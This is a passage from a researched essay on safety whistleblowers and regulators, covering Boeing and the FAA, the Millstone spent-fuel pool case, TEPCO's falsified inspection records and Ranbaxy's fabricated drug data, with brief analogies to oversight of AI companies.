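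The Act requires the FAA to approve individual members of a company's delegated team and to assign advisers who communicate with them directly. It also bars the agency from delegating work on safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Such a check might have caught the gap between the four-second reaction time in the guidance and the ten-second one in the simulator. However, the FAA was slow to carry out the law, and it missed a September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough skilled staff.

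### AIR21 and the case of John Barnett

Congress passed AIR21, the main American law against retaliation in aviation, in 2000. It originally protected employees of airlines and of their contractors. FAA staff, such as the inspectors who reported on Southwest Airlines, have to rely on other laws.

Under AIR21, a worker has 90 days after the retaliation to complain to OSHA, the workplace safety agency. The worker must show that a safety report contributed to the punishment. The employer can still win if it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. OSHA can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages, and either side can ask for a hearing before a judge at the Department of Labor.

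The 2020 Act extended this protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their contractors and suppliers. Boeing's engineers had no such clear protection when they raised their concerns about MCAS. The law alone probably would not have changed much, since several of them seem to have accepted their colleagues' reassurances. It would have mattered more to someone who still thought the aircraft was dangerous and was deciding whether to call the FAA.

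John Barnett's case shows how slow the remedy can be. Barnett was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory where Boeing builds the 787 Dreamliner, a larger aircraft than the MAX. He complained about metal shavings close to wiring, faulty emergency oxygen equipment and defective parts that had gone missing. In 2017 the FAA confirmed part of his account, finding that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 parts that did not meet requirements.

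Barnett filed an AIR21 complaint in January 2017, before the extension, and left Boeing that year. He said that managers had harassed him and damaged his career because he reported defects. Boeing denied retaliating. OSHA ruled for the company, and Barnett appealed. The law gives OSHA 60 days to investigate a complaint, but Barnett was still giving evidence in March 2024, seven years after he filed his. He died in Charleston during the week of his testimony, and the police concluded that he had taken his own life. Boeing later settled a lawsuit brought by his family.

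The FAA's finding about the missing parts did not settle whether Boeing had punished Barnett for reporting them. A regulator can confirm a hazard within months while the person who reported it spends years trying to prove retaliation. Other employees who see this may reasonably decide to keep quiet.

### The 787 disclosures

Barnett was one of several people who criticised how Boeing built the 787. Martin Bickeboeller, a senior Boeing engineer, told the Senate Commerce Committee that neither Boeing nor the FAA had adequately dealt with his warnings about suppliers that did not meet requirements. The committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report and Appendices* includes the formal complaint he filed in October 2021, which asked the FAA to take enforcement action.

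Boeing responded to the Senate report by saying that employees could raise concerns confidentially or anonymously and were protected against retaliation, according to Flying's *Senate Committee’s 737 Max Report Critical of FAA, Boeing*. But the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* describes the findings of an expert panel created by the 2020 Act as critical of the company. The panel included Javier de Luis, an aerospace lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose sister died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

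The most prominent disclosure about the 787 came in 2024 from Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer. He went to the FAA in January and testified to a Senate subcommittee in April. Salehpour said workers forced together the large sections that make up the 787's body and failed to fill small gaps at the joints properly, which could weaken the aircraft after years of flying. He also said managers threatened him and moved him to another programme after he complained.

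Boeing called Salehpour's claims about the 787's structure inaccurate. It said it had put a test airframe through 165,000 simulated flights, several times an aircraft's expected life, without finding fatigue, and that inspections of older 787s had found none either. This is substantial evidence, although a test on one airframe is reassuring only if Boeing built the others to the same standard. Salehpour was right that the gaps had been a problem, but he and Boeing disagreed over whether they were dangerous. Boeing had already stopped deliveries for long periods between 2020 and 2022, partly to deal with gaps that exceeded its own limits.

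The FAA investigated Salehpour's claims and allowed the 787 to keep flying. It has not publicly confirmed his warning about fatigue. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Boeing's data satisfied the agency or the agency found the question hard to resolve.

In April 2024, Boeing itself told the FAA about another 787 problem. An employee in South Carolina had seen what looked like irregularities in a required test where the wings join the body, and had told a manager. Boeing found that several people had recorded the test as complete without performing it. The FAA opened an investigation into whether staff had falsified records. Boeing said there was no immediate danger to aircraft in service, but it had to retest those still in production. The internal channel worked in this case, and the employee did not have to write to the board or testify before Congress.

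## Millstone and the engineer who challenged its refuelling practice

The FAA relied on Boeing's own staff to check much of the 737 MAX, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own employees at nuclear power plants. These resident inspectors work full-time at one site, where they can read the logs and watch the operators. At the Millstone plant in Waterford, Connecticut, NRC staff knew for years that operators were moving a reactor's entire load of fuel into a cooling pool, but an engineer at the company that ran the plant, George Galatis, was the one who asked whether the pool could handle the heat.

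### Hot fuel and a limited pool

Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down because its radioactive material continues to decay. Operators shut down Millstone 1, the oldest of the site's three reactors, about every 18 months to replace some of its fuel. They moved the used rods into a pool of water about 40 feet deep, where a cooling system carried the heat away. If that system failed for long enough, the water could boil. If the pool then lost enough water to expose the rods, they could overheat and release radioactive material.

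The plant's safety analysis report, which described the conditions the NRC had licensed, covered two cases. In the normal case, operators would move a third of the core (the fuel in the reactor) to the pool after letting it cool for 150 hours, and the pool's own cooling system was sufficient. In a case labelled "abnormal" or "emergency", they would move the whole core after 250 hours, and the pool would also need a second system that normally cooled the reactor.

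In practice, operators usually moved the whole core into the pool, and they did it early. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) lists ten refuellings between 1974 and 1991 in which they began moving the full core less than 250 hours after shutdown. In seven of those, they began before 150 hours. Galatis later found logs showing that fuel had been moved as early as 65 hours after shutdown, according to *Nuclear Warriors*, Time's cover story of March 1996. By a standard approximation, a core gives off roughly one and a half times as much heat at 65 hours as at 250.

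The plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, paid about $500,000 a day for replacement power while the reactor was down, so starting at 65 hours instead of 250 could save it nearly $4 million. The company and the NRC also defended emptying the reactor on safety grounds, saying it protected the maintenance workers inside.

### Three consultants agree with Galatis

Galatis raised the problem in 1992, after noticing that the company's safety analysis considered the failure of a minor cooling system when it should have considered that of the most important one. Time reports that when he told a colleague, George Betancourt, that they had better inform the NRC, Betancourt agreed but warned, "you do that, and you're dogmeat."

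The company first sought other opinions. In January 1993 Galatis asked for a consultant, Holtec International, which agreed that nobody had properly analysed the risk. Holtec later warned that losing the main cooling system could heat the pool to 216°F (102°C), just above boiling point. The company hired a second firm, which also sided with Galatis. It then consulted Jim Partlow, a retired NRC official, who spent four hours questioning Galatis about his motives and then read the technical reports. In March 1994, Partlow told the company that Galatis was right and that it should reward him.

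Eric DeBarba, the vice president responsible for nuclear engineering, told Time that the calculations were too cautious and that the dispute was a legitimate difference of professional opinion. He said experience showed that the pool was safe. This was a weak argument, because the pool had never had to hold a freshly unloaded core while the pool's main cooling system was out of action. In spring 1994 the company began moving the core in stages, but it did not change the cooling system.

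Northeast Utilities had a poor record with employees who raised concerns. In 1991, an internal report warned its chief executive about managers who tolerated deliberate rule-breaking. According to a 1996 company document cited by Time, 38% of employees did not trust management enough to raise concerns willingly. About two dozen people at Millstone said the company had dismissed or demoted them for reporting safety problems. These claims may not all be true, but the NRC fined the company three times between 1993 and 1997 for discriminating against employees who reported such problems.

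### What the NRC did with the warning

Galatis eventually hired a lawyer and went to the NRC. The agency had already had several chances to notice the problem.

| When | What NRC staff knew or received |
|---|---|
| By 1987 | Inspectors at the plant and officials at headquarters knew that Millstone moved full cores |
| June 1988 | The company told staff about the practice, then asked to store more fuel. Its analysis assumed waits of 150 and 250 hours |
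| June 1993 | The NRC's project manager for Millstone 1 learned that the practice was a problem but did not tell his superiors |
| October 1993 | The company reported that the pool might have exceeded its temperature limit, but left out at least seven early starts |
| April 1994 | The NRC recorded a minor violation without formally citing the company |

The company's filings had misled the agency. The 1988 request described waiting periods that operators usually hadn't followed, and the 1993 report described a hypothetical refuelling that was safer than many of the real ones. The NRC said in 1999 that it would have taken stronger action in 1994 if it had known how often operators started early. But the agency's own inspectors worked at the plant, where the operators' logs were kept.

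Galatis waited four months to hear from an investigator at the NRC. The investigator then discussed his allegations with Northeast Utilities, a breach of confidentiality that the agency called "inadvertent", according to Time. In June 1995 the project manager visited Millstone to discuss Galatis's concerns with the company's licensing staff but would not meet Galatis. Betancourt gave evidence to an NRC inspector in July. Less than a week later, by his account, a personnel officer told him he was not a team player and went over the company's dismissal policies with him. She called his version "slanted".

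An NRC inspector, Ken Jenison, forced the company to change course. In July 1995 he told managers that he would oppose any attempt to settle the matter with internal paperwork, and that they would need the NRC to amend the plant's licence before they could move another full core. The company applied for the amendment on 28 July. Galatis helped to write the application, and the plan included cooling improvements he had wanted for three years.

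### The petition and the cover story

Galatis then asked the NRC to reject it. On 21 August 1995 he and We the People, a group that supported nuclear whistleblowers, filed a petition under a rule that lets anyone ask the agency to act against a plant. They accused the company of knowingly breaking its licence for about 20 years and of making false statements to get earlier amendments. They also asked the NRC to suspend the licence for 60 days.

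The NRC refused to block the amendment. It checked the design and the company's analysis, held a public meeting near the plant on 8 November, and approved the change the next day. The approval was defensible because the new plan was safer than the old practice, but it gave the company permission for routine full-core moves before anyone had ruled on its past conduct.

The petition had more effect through the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency itself. *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996), a paper by the NRC's chief administrator, reports that the Inspector General investigated after receiving the petition and presented preliminary findings in public on 5 December. Eight days later, the agency ordered the company to explain under oath how it would run unit 1 within its licence. The Inspector General's final report came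 out on 21 December.

Time published its cover story the following March, after the NRC had taken these steps. The magazine therefore did not start the crackdown, though its reporter's questions may have sped it up. The NRC's chair, Shirley Ann Jackson, had already ordered a check of fuel handling at all 110 American reactors when she spoke to Time. The article turned a local dispute into a national one and made it harder for the agency to drop the matter.

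### Why the resident inspectors saw no violation

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC's regional staff knew about the full-core moves but did not know that the moves departed from the normal case in the safety analysis report. Headquarters had chances to examine the practice but did not take them. The NRC (1995) told Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut that the Inspector General had found no evidence that NRC staff conspired with the company to hide the practice.

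The Inspector General also explained, in a passage quoted in a letter from the local congressman (Gejdenson, 1996), that the resident inspectors "did not receive guidance or briefings specific to that facility". They were unfamiliar with Millstone's refuelling procedures, and often assumed that the plant was allowed to move full cores because they had seen other plants do it. An inspector who works at a nuclear plant every day, or an evaluator embedded at an AI company, can easily assume that a common practice is permitted.

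The NRC's final ruling, in 1999, makes the inspectors look somewhat better. The agency decided that routinely moving the full core was not a violation, because the words "abnormal" and "emergency" did not commit the company to doing it rarely, and the NRC had itself encouraged plants to empty their reactors during maintenance. The violation was moving fuel too soon after shutdown. On this reading, the inspectors were right to accept the full-core moves, which they could easily see, but they missed how soon the moves began. They could have found this by comparing the operators' logs with the safety analysis report.

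Jackson described the NRC as essentially an auditing agency, with four inspectors for every three plants, and said it had to concentrate on the most serious risks. "We can miss things," she told Time. Spent fuel pools were not a high priority. Years later, an audit found that the NRC still had no set process for inspecting them, because its routine inspections focused on damage to fuel inside the reactor, according to ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste Vol. 8 No. 7*.

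Critics thought the agency was too deferential to the industry, and that better briefings would not fix this. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC manager who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. Galatis found a draft NRC inspection report about the Millstone pool in the company's files, which someone at the agency had emailed to the company's licensing department. The Inspector General, Leo Norton, wanted to know why it was there. He told Time that "the agency completely failed". He had found no conspiracy over the earlier refuellings, but was still investigating whether the agency and the company had colluded after Galatis came forward.

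### How dangerous was it?

No one was hurt, and the NRC ultimately concluded that the early starts had no actual safety consequences. With both cooling systems running, the plant could always remove more heat than the fuel produced, and the pool never exceeded its limit of 150°F (66°C).

But in most of these refuellings the fuel produced more heat than the pool's own cooling system was designed to remove. The operators depended on the second system, and between 1980 and 1991 they connected the two without a written procedure. The NRC said this made the cooling potentially less reliable. A good record over a dozen or so refuellings is also weak evidence of what would have happened if a major pump had failed at a critical time.

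Even then, the operators would probably have had time to act. The NRC later calculated that, for one common type of reactor, water covering fuel that had cooled for 60 days would take at least 100 hours to heat up and boil down to three feet above the rods. Millstone's fuel had cooled for only days and was much hotter, so its operators would have had less time. Boiling would still have been a slower emergency than a loss of cooling inside a running reactor.

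A leak could have drained the pool faster. In 1984, a seal failed at Haddam Neck, another Northeast Utilities plant, and 200,000 gallons drained in 20 minutes from a channel next to the fuel pool. A closed gate separated the channel from the pool. The NRC maintained that the chance of a pool draining was tiny. Time reports that David Lochbaum, an engineer who had reported similar cooling problems at a Pennsylvania plant, objected that the agency's analysis assumed a third of a reactor core was in the pool, when many plants moved the whole core there.

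Galatis seems to have been right that the company was operating outside its safety analysis, and right to want better cooling. The evidence doesn't show that Millstone was close to a disaster, but a regulator still needs to hear about such problems because it uses the safety analysis to judge whether a plant could survive a failure.

### Three closed reactors

Unit 1 had shut down for refuelling in November 1995 and never restarted. Units 2 and 3 closed in February and March 1996 because of other faults. In June the NRC put all three in the worst category on its watch list, so they could not reopen without a vote of the commissioners.

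Investigators sent to examine one pool found trouble across the site. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) describes safety equipment that had not worked properly for long periods, and problems that the company's staff had identified but managers had not fixed. The return piping in the unit 1 pool lacked the small holes meant to stop water siphoning out. The company had left them out during modifications in 1978 and 1988, and did not notice until August 1995.

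The proposed fine was $2.1 million, the largest in the NRC's history at the time, according to Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends 2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations*. One early refuelling could have saved the company more than that. The shutdown cost far more than the fine, since two years of replacement power for unit 1 alone, at $500,000 a day, would cost about $365 million.

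The company paid no separate fine for moving fuel too early. The NRC issued its findings on the practice in 1999, nearly seven years after Galatis raised the issue, and by then the five-year time limit had expired for most of the violations. The agency said it would not have imposed a fine anyway, because the company had replaced its management and kept the reactors closed for so long.

In September 1999 Northeast Utilities companies pleaded guilty to 25 federal felonies and agreed to pay $10 million. The charges concerned water pollution and false statements about the training of reactor operators, though the pleas are sometimes described as the end of the Galatis case. By then units 2 and 3 had reopened, and the company had permanently closed unit 1 in July 1998.

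### Reporting a concern to the NRC now

The NRC also tried to change how Northeast Utilities treated its staff. In October 1996 it ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns before restarting the reactors, and to hire an independent body to oversee the plan. Few regulators have gone so far. The order made the whole site's income depend on whether employees could speak up, whereas a retaliation case compensates one person after the fact.

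In May 1996 the NRC issued a policy statement for the rest of the industry on workers' freedom to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. It had been working on the policy since before the petition, so Millstone was not the only cause. The statement asks companies to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which people feel free to report problems to their managers or to the NRC. Because the statement is not a binding rule, the agency can't fine a company just for failing to maintain such an environment, though it can fine one for punishing a particular worker for raising concerns.

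A worker who wants to report a hazard today can phone or write to the NRC, or speak to a resident inspector. The agency treats the report as an allegation, meaning an unverified claim of wrongdoing or inadequate safety. A panel of managers decides how urgent it is and what to do. They can send inspectors, ask the Office of Investigations to look for deliberate wrongdoing, or ask the company for an explanation and check its answer. The NRC normally acknowledges the report within 30 days and writes again with its conclusions.

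Asking the company saves inspectors' time, but it gives the company another chance to answer only partially, as Northeast Utilities did in 1993. It can also help managers guess who complained. The NRC is supposed to weigh this risk before asking, and it generally keeps the person's name confidential, though it does not promise to in every case. Galatis could hardly have stayed anonymous under any procedure, because he had been arguing with his managers about the pool for well over a year.

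Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects employees of nuclear plant operators and their contractors from retaliation if they report suspected violations of nuclear safety law to their employer or the government, refuse to take part in them, or give evidence. A worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, twice as long as an aviation worker has under AIR21. The two laws have similar burdens of proof and remedies.

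If the department has not reached a final decision within a year, the worker can take the case to a federal court. Section 211 also forbids the NRC to put off dealing with a serious hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending, but it does not require the agency to agree with the worker about the hazard. When Galatis took his case to the NRC, officials there had known about the full-core moves for years and had not stopped them.

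## Falsified inspection records at Tokyo Electric Power

At Millstone, an inspector could have found the early fuel moves by comparing the operators' logs with the safety analysis. That kind of check would have failed at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast, because the inspection records were false. The Japanese government learned of this from a man who had inspected the plant for a contractor. The government then spent most of the next two years asking the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), whether he was right.

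### A letter about a steam dryer

Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American nuclear inspector, had worked at Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric (GE), according to The New York Times' *Safety Becomes Victim in Japan’s Nuclear Collusion* (2011). In July 2000 he wrote to Japan's trade ministry, which then regulated nuclear safety, about a 1989 inspection of the steam dryer in reactor 1. The dryer removes water droplets from steam on its way to the turbine. According to an official chronology, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002), he claimed that inspectors had found cracks in six places, bad enough to require a new dryer, and that he had to sign a report that left this out.

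The ministry could not have seen this from its paperwork. Its inspectors periodically checked the equipment most important to safety, but TEPCO carried out many other checks itself while a reactor was shut down. A GE subsidiary had inspected the dryer, and TEPCO kept the report and decided what to tell the ministry. It told officials about two of the three cracks listed in the report, and maintained that the third had been too minor to mention. An official who compared the report with what TEPCO had submitted would have found, at worst, a disagreement about one small crack. Fabricated data in drug applications, such as those of the Indian company Ranbaxy, can deceive a regulator in the same way.

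### Two years of questions

The day after Sugaoka's letter arrived, the ministry phoned TEPCO. It asked whether there had been six cracks in the dryer, whether workers had installed it back to front, and whether TEPCO had given the right date for finding the damage. TEPCO answered a day later, using a microfilm copy of the inspection report. GE's subsidiary said it no longer had the relevant documents. In September officials went to the plant, read the records and looked at what remained of the dryer, which TEPCO had replaced in 1991 and put in a waste store. They did not find the problems Sugaoka had described, according to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002).

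In November Sugaoka wrote again, saying that GE had dismissed a technician for deliberately putting a wrench at the bottom of a reactor. The ministry's request to TEPCO named reactor 1, and TEPCO eventually replied that it had not done the work in question on that reactor at that time. That may have been true, but it didn't help the government investigate, because the wrench had been in reactor 3. Nobody corrected the mistake until GE did in May 2002. A phone call to Sugaoka might have cleared up the confusion much sooner.

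In January 2001 the case passed to a new regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA kept sending questions to TEPCO until October, when it decided to ask GE directly, 15 months after the first letter.

GE searched its files and found a 1989 report on the dryer that TEPCO said it did not recognise. GE owed TEPCO confidentiality as a customer, so in February 2002 it asked TEPCO for permission to give the report to NISA. TEPCO took almost three weeks to agree. GE then told NISA that it suspected alterations in other reports too. By June GE had described 26 further cases to TEPCO and said that GE staff had altered records and hidden facts at TEPCO's request. NISA had finally found a second set of records, kept by a company whose interests differed somewhat from TEPCO's.

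The delay was partly due to a lack of staff. In *規制システムと企業コンプライアンス活動との協働*, a law journal article comparing Japanese and American nuclear whistleblowing, Tanabe (田邉) found that only four officials were handling whistleblower reports in May 2001, and all four had other duties. In the United States, the NRC's technical staff spent 56,749 hours on such reports in 2000, roughly the work of 30 people full-time. The NRC needed a bigger team because it oversaw more reactors and received hundreds of reports a year. But so few officials were still poorly placed to challenge Japan's largest power company on engineering.

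### What the ministry revealed about Sugaoka

Japan already had a law to protect people like Sugaoka. In December 1999, after a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant, the country had given nuclear workers the right to report violations to the government. An operator that punished them for reporting could be fined, and the individuals responsible could face up to a year in prison.

On 25 December 2000, ministry officials met TEPCO and gave it papers setting out the allegations. TEPCO says it first asked them to explain how the new reporting system would work, and took the papers when they insisted. A review panel set up by the minister later found that the instructions to TEPCO had included a legible signature and other personal information that TEPCO did not need, and called the disclosure "extremely inappropriate". On 27 November 2002, the head of NISA admitted to the Diet, Japan's parliament,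 that officials had given TEPCO material from which it could identify the informant. Tanabe quotes both the panel and the testimony.

Unnamed sources told The Japan Times that the papers also included records of Sugaoka's conversations with officials, and that these records named him. The ministry handed over the papers, although the newspaper blamed NISA, which did not exist until the following month.

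In August 2000 Sugaoka told the ministry that he did not want it to reveal his identity, but when he wrote again in November, he said it could tell the people concerned. The head of NISA told the Diet that Sugaoka had agreed to this once he had found a new job. The ministry therefore had some form of consent by the time it met TEPCO, though "the people concerned" is vague, and Sugaoka might not have expected it to include the company he was accusing of fraud. The panel's criticism holds either way, because TEPCO could have searched its files without knowing who had written the letter.

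How much the disclosure harmed him is less clear. The New York Times (2011) reported that it effectively blackballed him from the industry. This is compatible with the testimony about a new job if the job was outside nuclear power, but the official findings do not settle the question. An anonymous channel would have kept his name from TEPCO, and officials would have lost little, since they hardly used the chance to question him. Such a channel is also a possibility for AI company employees.

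### Twenty-nine suspected cases

NISA and TEPCO made the affair public on 29 August 2002. They announced 29 suspected cases of false records and similar misconduct from the late 1980s and the 1990s. NISA gave its verdict on 1 October:

| NISA's finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Possible breach of technical standards or of the duty to keep records | 6 |
| Possible failure to report to the government, or a false report | 5 |
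| Poor practice in the company's own inspections | 5 |
| No problem found | 13 |

TEPCO's internal inquiry, which interviewed about 70 people, also found misconduct in 16 of the 29 cases. Some of the most serious cases involved cracks in the core shrouds of five reactors at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants. A core shroud is a steel cylinder around the fuel that directs the flow of cooling water.

Some staff had hidden problems from government inspectors who were checking the equipment in person. In 1992 workers at reactor 5 of Fukushima Daiichi found that a bolt on a cover was not fully tight. According to TEPCO, no one told the ministry's inspector, and workers dealt with the bolt after he had completed his inspection.

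NISA said that none of the equipment still in use posed an immediate danger. The anti-nuclear group NIRS objected that this assessment relied on TEPCO's own calculations, a fair complaint given that the company had just admitted to falsifying records. However, most of the cases were at least seven years old. Hanaoka points out in *東電虚偽記載事件にみる原子力発電の社会的な受容* that TEPCO had inspected the same parts again since then, because Japanese reactors had a full inspection every 13 months.

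Four days after the announcement, TEPCO said its chairman, its president, the vice-president in charge of nuclear power and two senior advisers would resign. It disciplined 35 people in its nuclear business, and the ministry disciplined officials including the head of NISA. Other power companies then disclosed cracks at their own plants. Chubu Electric had omitted eight cracks from its reports on one reactor, according to Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*.

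### The rigged leak test

In October TEPCO admitted to worse misconduct, involving leak tests of the containment at reactor 1 of Fukushima Daiichi. The containment is the sealed structure around a reactor that is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Operators test it by filling it with pressurized air and measuring how much escapes. The limit at reactor 1 was 0.5% a day.

During the containment leak-rate tests in 1991 and 1992, staff secretly pumped in compressed air to replace some of the air that was leaking. If a containment were losing 0.8% of its air a day, for example, adding 0.4% would make the loss look like 0.4%, and the containment would pass. Five outside lawyers concluded that several employees had taken part, according to TEPCO's *原子炉格納容器漏洩率検査に係る問題について（最終報告）* (2002). Hitachi, a contractor, also admitted being involved.

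The company cheated during one of the government's own inspections, so self-inspection cannot explain the cheating. The three-year time limit for prosecuting it under electricity law had expired, much as the NRC's time limit had at Millstone. The ministry could still act under the reactor law and decided to close reactor 1 for a year.

TEPCO also had to stop reactors to inspect them again. Hanaoka writes that the power supply in TEPCO's region had become critical by the summer of 2003. Staff had hidden cracks partly to avoid losing generating time, but the company lost far more of it to these shutdowns.

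### A standard that allowed no cracks

TEPCO said its maintenance staff cared most about finishing inspections on schedule and restarting reactors, and came to believe that they did not have to report a fault if it was not dangerous. This account is self-serving, but the law did give staff a reason to think that way.

Japan's technical standard for reactors in service was in effect a standard for building new ones. Tanabe explains that it allowed no cracks in core support structures, even if engineers could show that a crack was harmless and track its growth. A company that reported a small crack could therefore face an expensive repair with no safety benefit. Some engineers probably thought they were avoiding a pointless rule. But once they decided for themselves which cracks mattered, the government could not check their judgement.

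Japan changed the rule in December 2002. Companies now had to carry out regular inspections that had been voluntary, assess how any crack would develop, and report the results to the government. They could keep running a reactor with a crack if the assessment showed it was safe. NISA also planned unannounced checks during preparations for its own inspections, and said it would station inspectors at key points to prevent cheating.

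### Protection for people who report

NISA rewrote its procedures for whistleblowers on 30 October 2002. A committee of outside experts would oversee each case, officials would follow detailed rules on protecting whistleblowers' names, and an investigation would normally take no more than six months. Workers could also report to the Nuclear Safety Commission.

The new system had handled 30 cases by February 2006, and NISA found no violation or safety problem in nearly all of them. In the United States, the NRC confirmed about 36% of the reports it investigated between 1997 and October 2005. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the NRC counted any report that proved accurate, however minor. But Tanabe also found that NISA had never used its power to enter and inspect a site in response to a report. It still relied mainly on asking the company, as it had in Sugaoka's case.

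The law also had a gap that could have affected Sugaoka. It covered contractors' employees but punished only the nuclear operator. If, without being told to, a contractor dismissed one of its own workers to please the operator, the contractor probably broke no rule. Workers who suffered retaliation had no special procedure for getting their jobs or wages back and had to sue.

In 2004 Japan passed the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers workers in every industry. It made dismissal for a protected report invalid, but originally set no penalty for the employer. An amendment passed in 2025, which takes effect on 1 December 2026, makes it a crime to dismiss or discipline someone for such a report. If the punishment comes within a year of the report, courts will presume that it was retaliation. The amendment also forbids employers to try to identify a whistleblower without good reason. In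 the TEPCO case, the company could easily identify the whistleblower because the ministry had given it the papers.

### Eight million pages

After the scandal, TEPCO spent five months reviewing about eight million pages of old inspection records. TEPCO's *原子力発電所点検作業の不祥事に対する再発防止と安全確保に向けた今後の取り組み* (2004) reports that the review found 73 matters that needed improvement, but no breaches of technical standards or reporting duties.

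In late 2006 the ministry ordered TEPCO to look for falsified data in inspections required by law. This time the company used questionnaires, interviews and group discussions with its staff. In January 2007 it reported seven cases affecting 13 reactors at its three nuclear plants, according to TEPCO's *検査データの改ざんに係る追加の報告徴収についての報告* (2007). The earlier review had missed all seven, perhaps partly because it concentrated on the company's voluntary inspections. Even so, staff may remember writing a false number that is very hard to find by reading the records because it was copied consistently from one document to the next.

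### The 2011 accident

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that the Fukushima Daiichi plant needed to cool its fuel, and three reactors melted down. The cracks and false records did not cause the disaster. Twenty years before it, TEPCO had replaced the steam dryer described in Sugaoka's letter.

The two cases do share a motive. In October 2012 TEPCO admitted that it had known its defences against natural disasters were inadequate, but had played down the tsunami risk. Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012) quotes the company's "latent fear" that it would have to shut the plant until it made improvements.

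*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, from Japan's parliament, the National Diet, was harsher. It called the accident man-made, blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and moved nuclear safety to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Under its *原子力施設安全情報申告制度*, the authority invites reports by phone, email or post and promises to handle them without identifying the sender.

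## Ranbaxy's fabricated drug data

TEPCO's false records hid cracks in equipment that officials could, in principle, have inspected themselves. Ranbaxy Laboratories, then India's largest drugmaker, fabricated test results for medicines, and the FDA had little else to judge the medicines by. Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy manager who had checked the company's data, wrote to the agency in 2005. Inspectors arrived within a year, but the FDA took about three years to ban imports from two of Ranbaxy's plants.

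### How the FDA approves a generic drug

A generic drug is a copy of a medicine that another company developed. The maker of a new drug has to run clinical trials to show that the drug works. Since 1984, generic drugmakers have been able to skip most of that work by filing an Abbreviated New Drug Application, which relies on the original drug's trials and adds data showing that the copy is equivalent.

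Two kinds of data matter most. In a bioequivalence test, volunteers take the copy and the original, and a laboratory measures how much of the drug is in their blood over several hours. The levels from the two drugs should nearly match. In a stability test, the company stores samples at a fixed temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, such as 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The results show whether the drug keeps its strength and stays pure until its expiry date.

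The FDA mostly judges the paperwork that companies submit. Eban's *Dirty medicine* (2013), a Fortune investigation based on more than 1,000 confidential company documents, quotes Gary Buehler, who ran the agency's generic drugs office for ten years: "We depend on that information to be truthful." The agency can also inspect factories, but in 2009 regulators inspected only 11% of foreign plants, against 40% of American ones. Inspections abroad came with weeks of warning and could last less than a week, while those in the United States were unannounced and could last up to six weeks.

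The FDA had already tightened its rules once, after several generic drugmakers fabricated data and bribed agency officials in the late 1980s. The new rules required companies to make three large trial batches, undergo an inspection and have an independent firm run the bioequivalence tests. The drugmaker chooses and pays that firm, which weakens the safeguard.

Companies also had a strong reason to hurry. The first company to challenge a patent successfully could sell its copy for six months without competition from other generics, at up to 80% of the original's price. After that the price fell to about 5% of the original's, so a pill sold in the first six months could bring in 16 times as much as one sold later. A company could save almost a year by making up the results of a 12-month stability test instead of running it.

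According to former employees, Ranbaxy tested small laboratory batches, which were cheaper and easier to control, and told the FDA they were the large ones. Sometimes it bought the brand-name drug and tested that instead of its own. The curves then matched closely because the laboratory was comparing the brand-name drug with itself. Well-fabricated data can look better than real data, so a reviewer who sees only the application has no reason to suspect a problem.

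### Thakur's review

In August 2004 Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's new head of research, showed Thakur a letter from the World Health Organization. The organization's inspectors had visited Vimta, an outside laboratory that tested Ranbaxy's AIDS medicines, and found identical results for different patients. Another executive had told Kumar that the problem went well beyond Vimta. Kumar asked Thakur to put his other work aside and check every drug in every market.

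Thakur gave each of his project managers a region and had them compare the company's manufacturing data with what it had told regulators. Within ten days they had enough for a preliminary report. For most products in many countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Russia and Thailand, Ranbaxy had submitted data that was invented or that came from other products or countries. It had fully and accurately tested only 8 of the 163 products it had sold in Brazil since 2000. For its HIV drugs, it had blended ingredients that failed purity tests with good ones until the mixture passed.

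Thakur's team also heard that officials had forged and backdated a written procedure, then left it overnight in a steam room to make it look old. An inspector who asked for the procedure would have found it in the file.

Accounts differ on how much Ranbaxy's leaders already knew. Thakur says a company official told him that management dictated the results it wanted. The official denies this and says management ordered the review because it did not know about the misconduct. But Kumar, when he sent the findings to the chief executive, Brian Tempest, wrote that some of the problems had apparently been visible more than a year earlier and that he could find no sign of anyone trying to fix them.

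On 14 October 2004 Kumar presented 24 slides that Thakur had prepared to the scientific committee of Ranbaxy's board. Tempest and the board's chairman attended, and the company secretary had to leave the room, according to The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019), an extract from Eban's later book. The Quint, also drawing on the book, reports that someone destroyed the minutes. The slides did not yet include data for the American market. Thakur's best evidence therefore concerned countries where the FDA had no authority, though it gave the agency good reason to distrust Ranbaxy's American applications too.

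When Thakur pressed the issue, the company accused him of downloading pornography, according to Samaj Weekly's summary of the book. He left in April 2005 and wrote to the FDA under a false name later that year.

### Samples in the refrigerator

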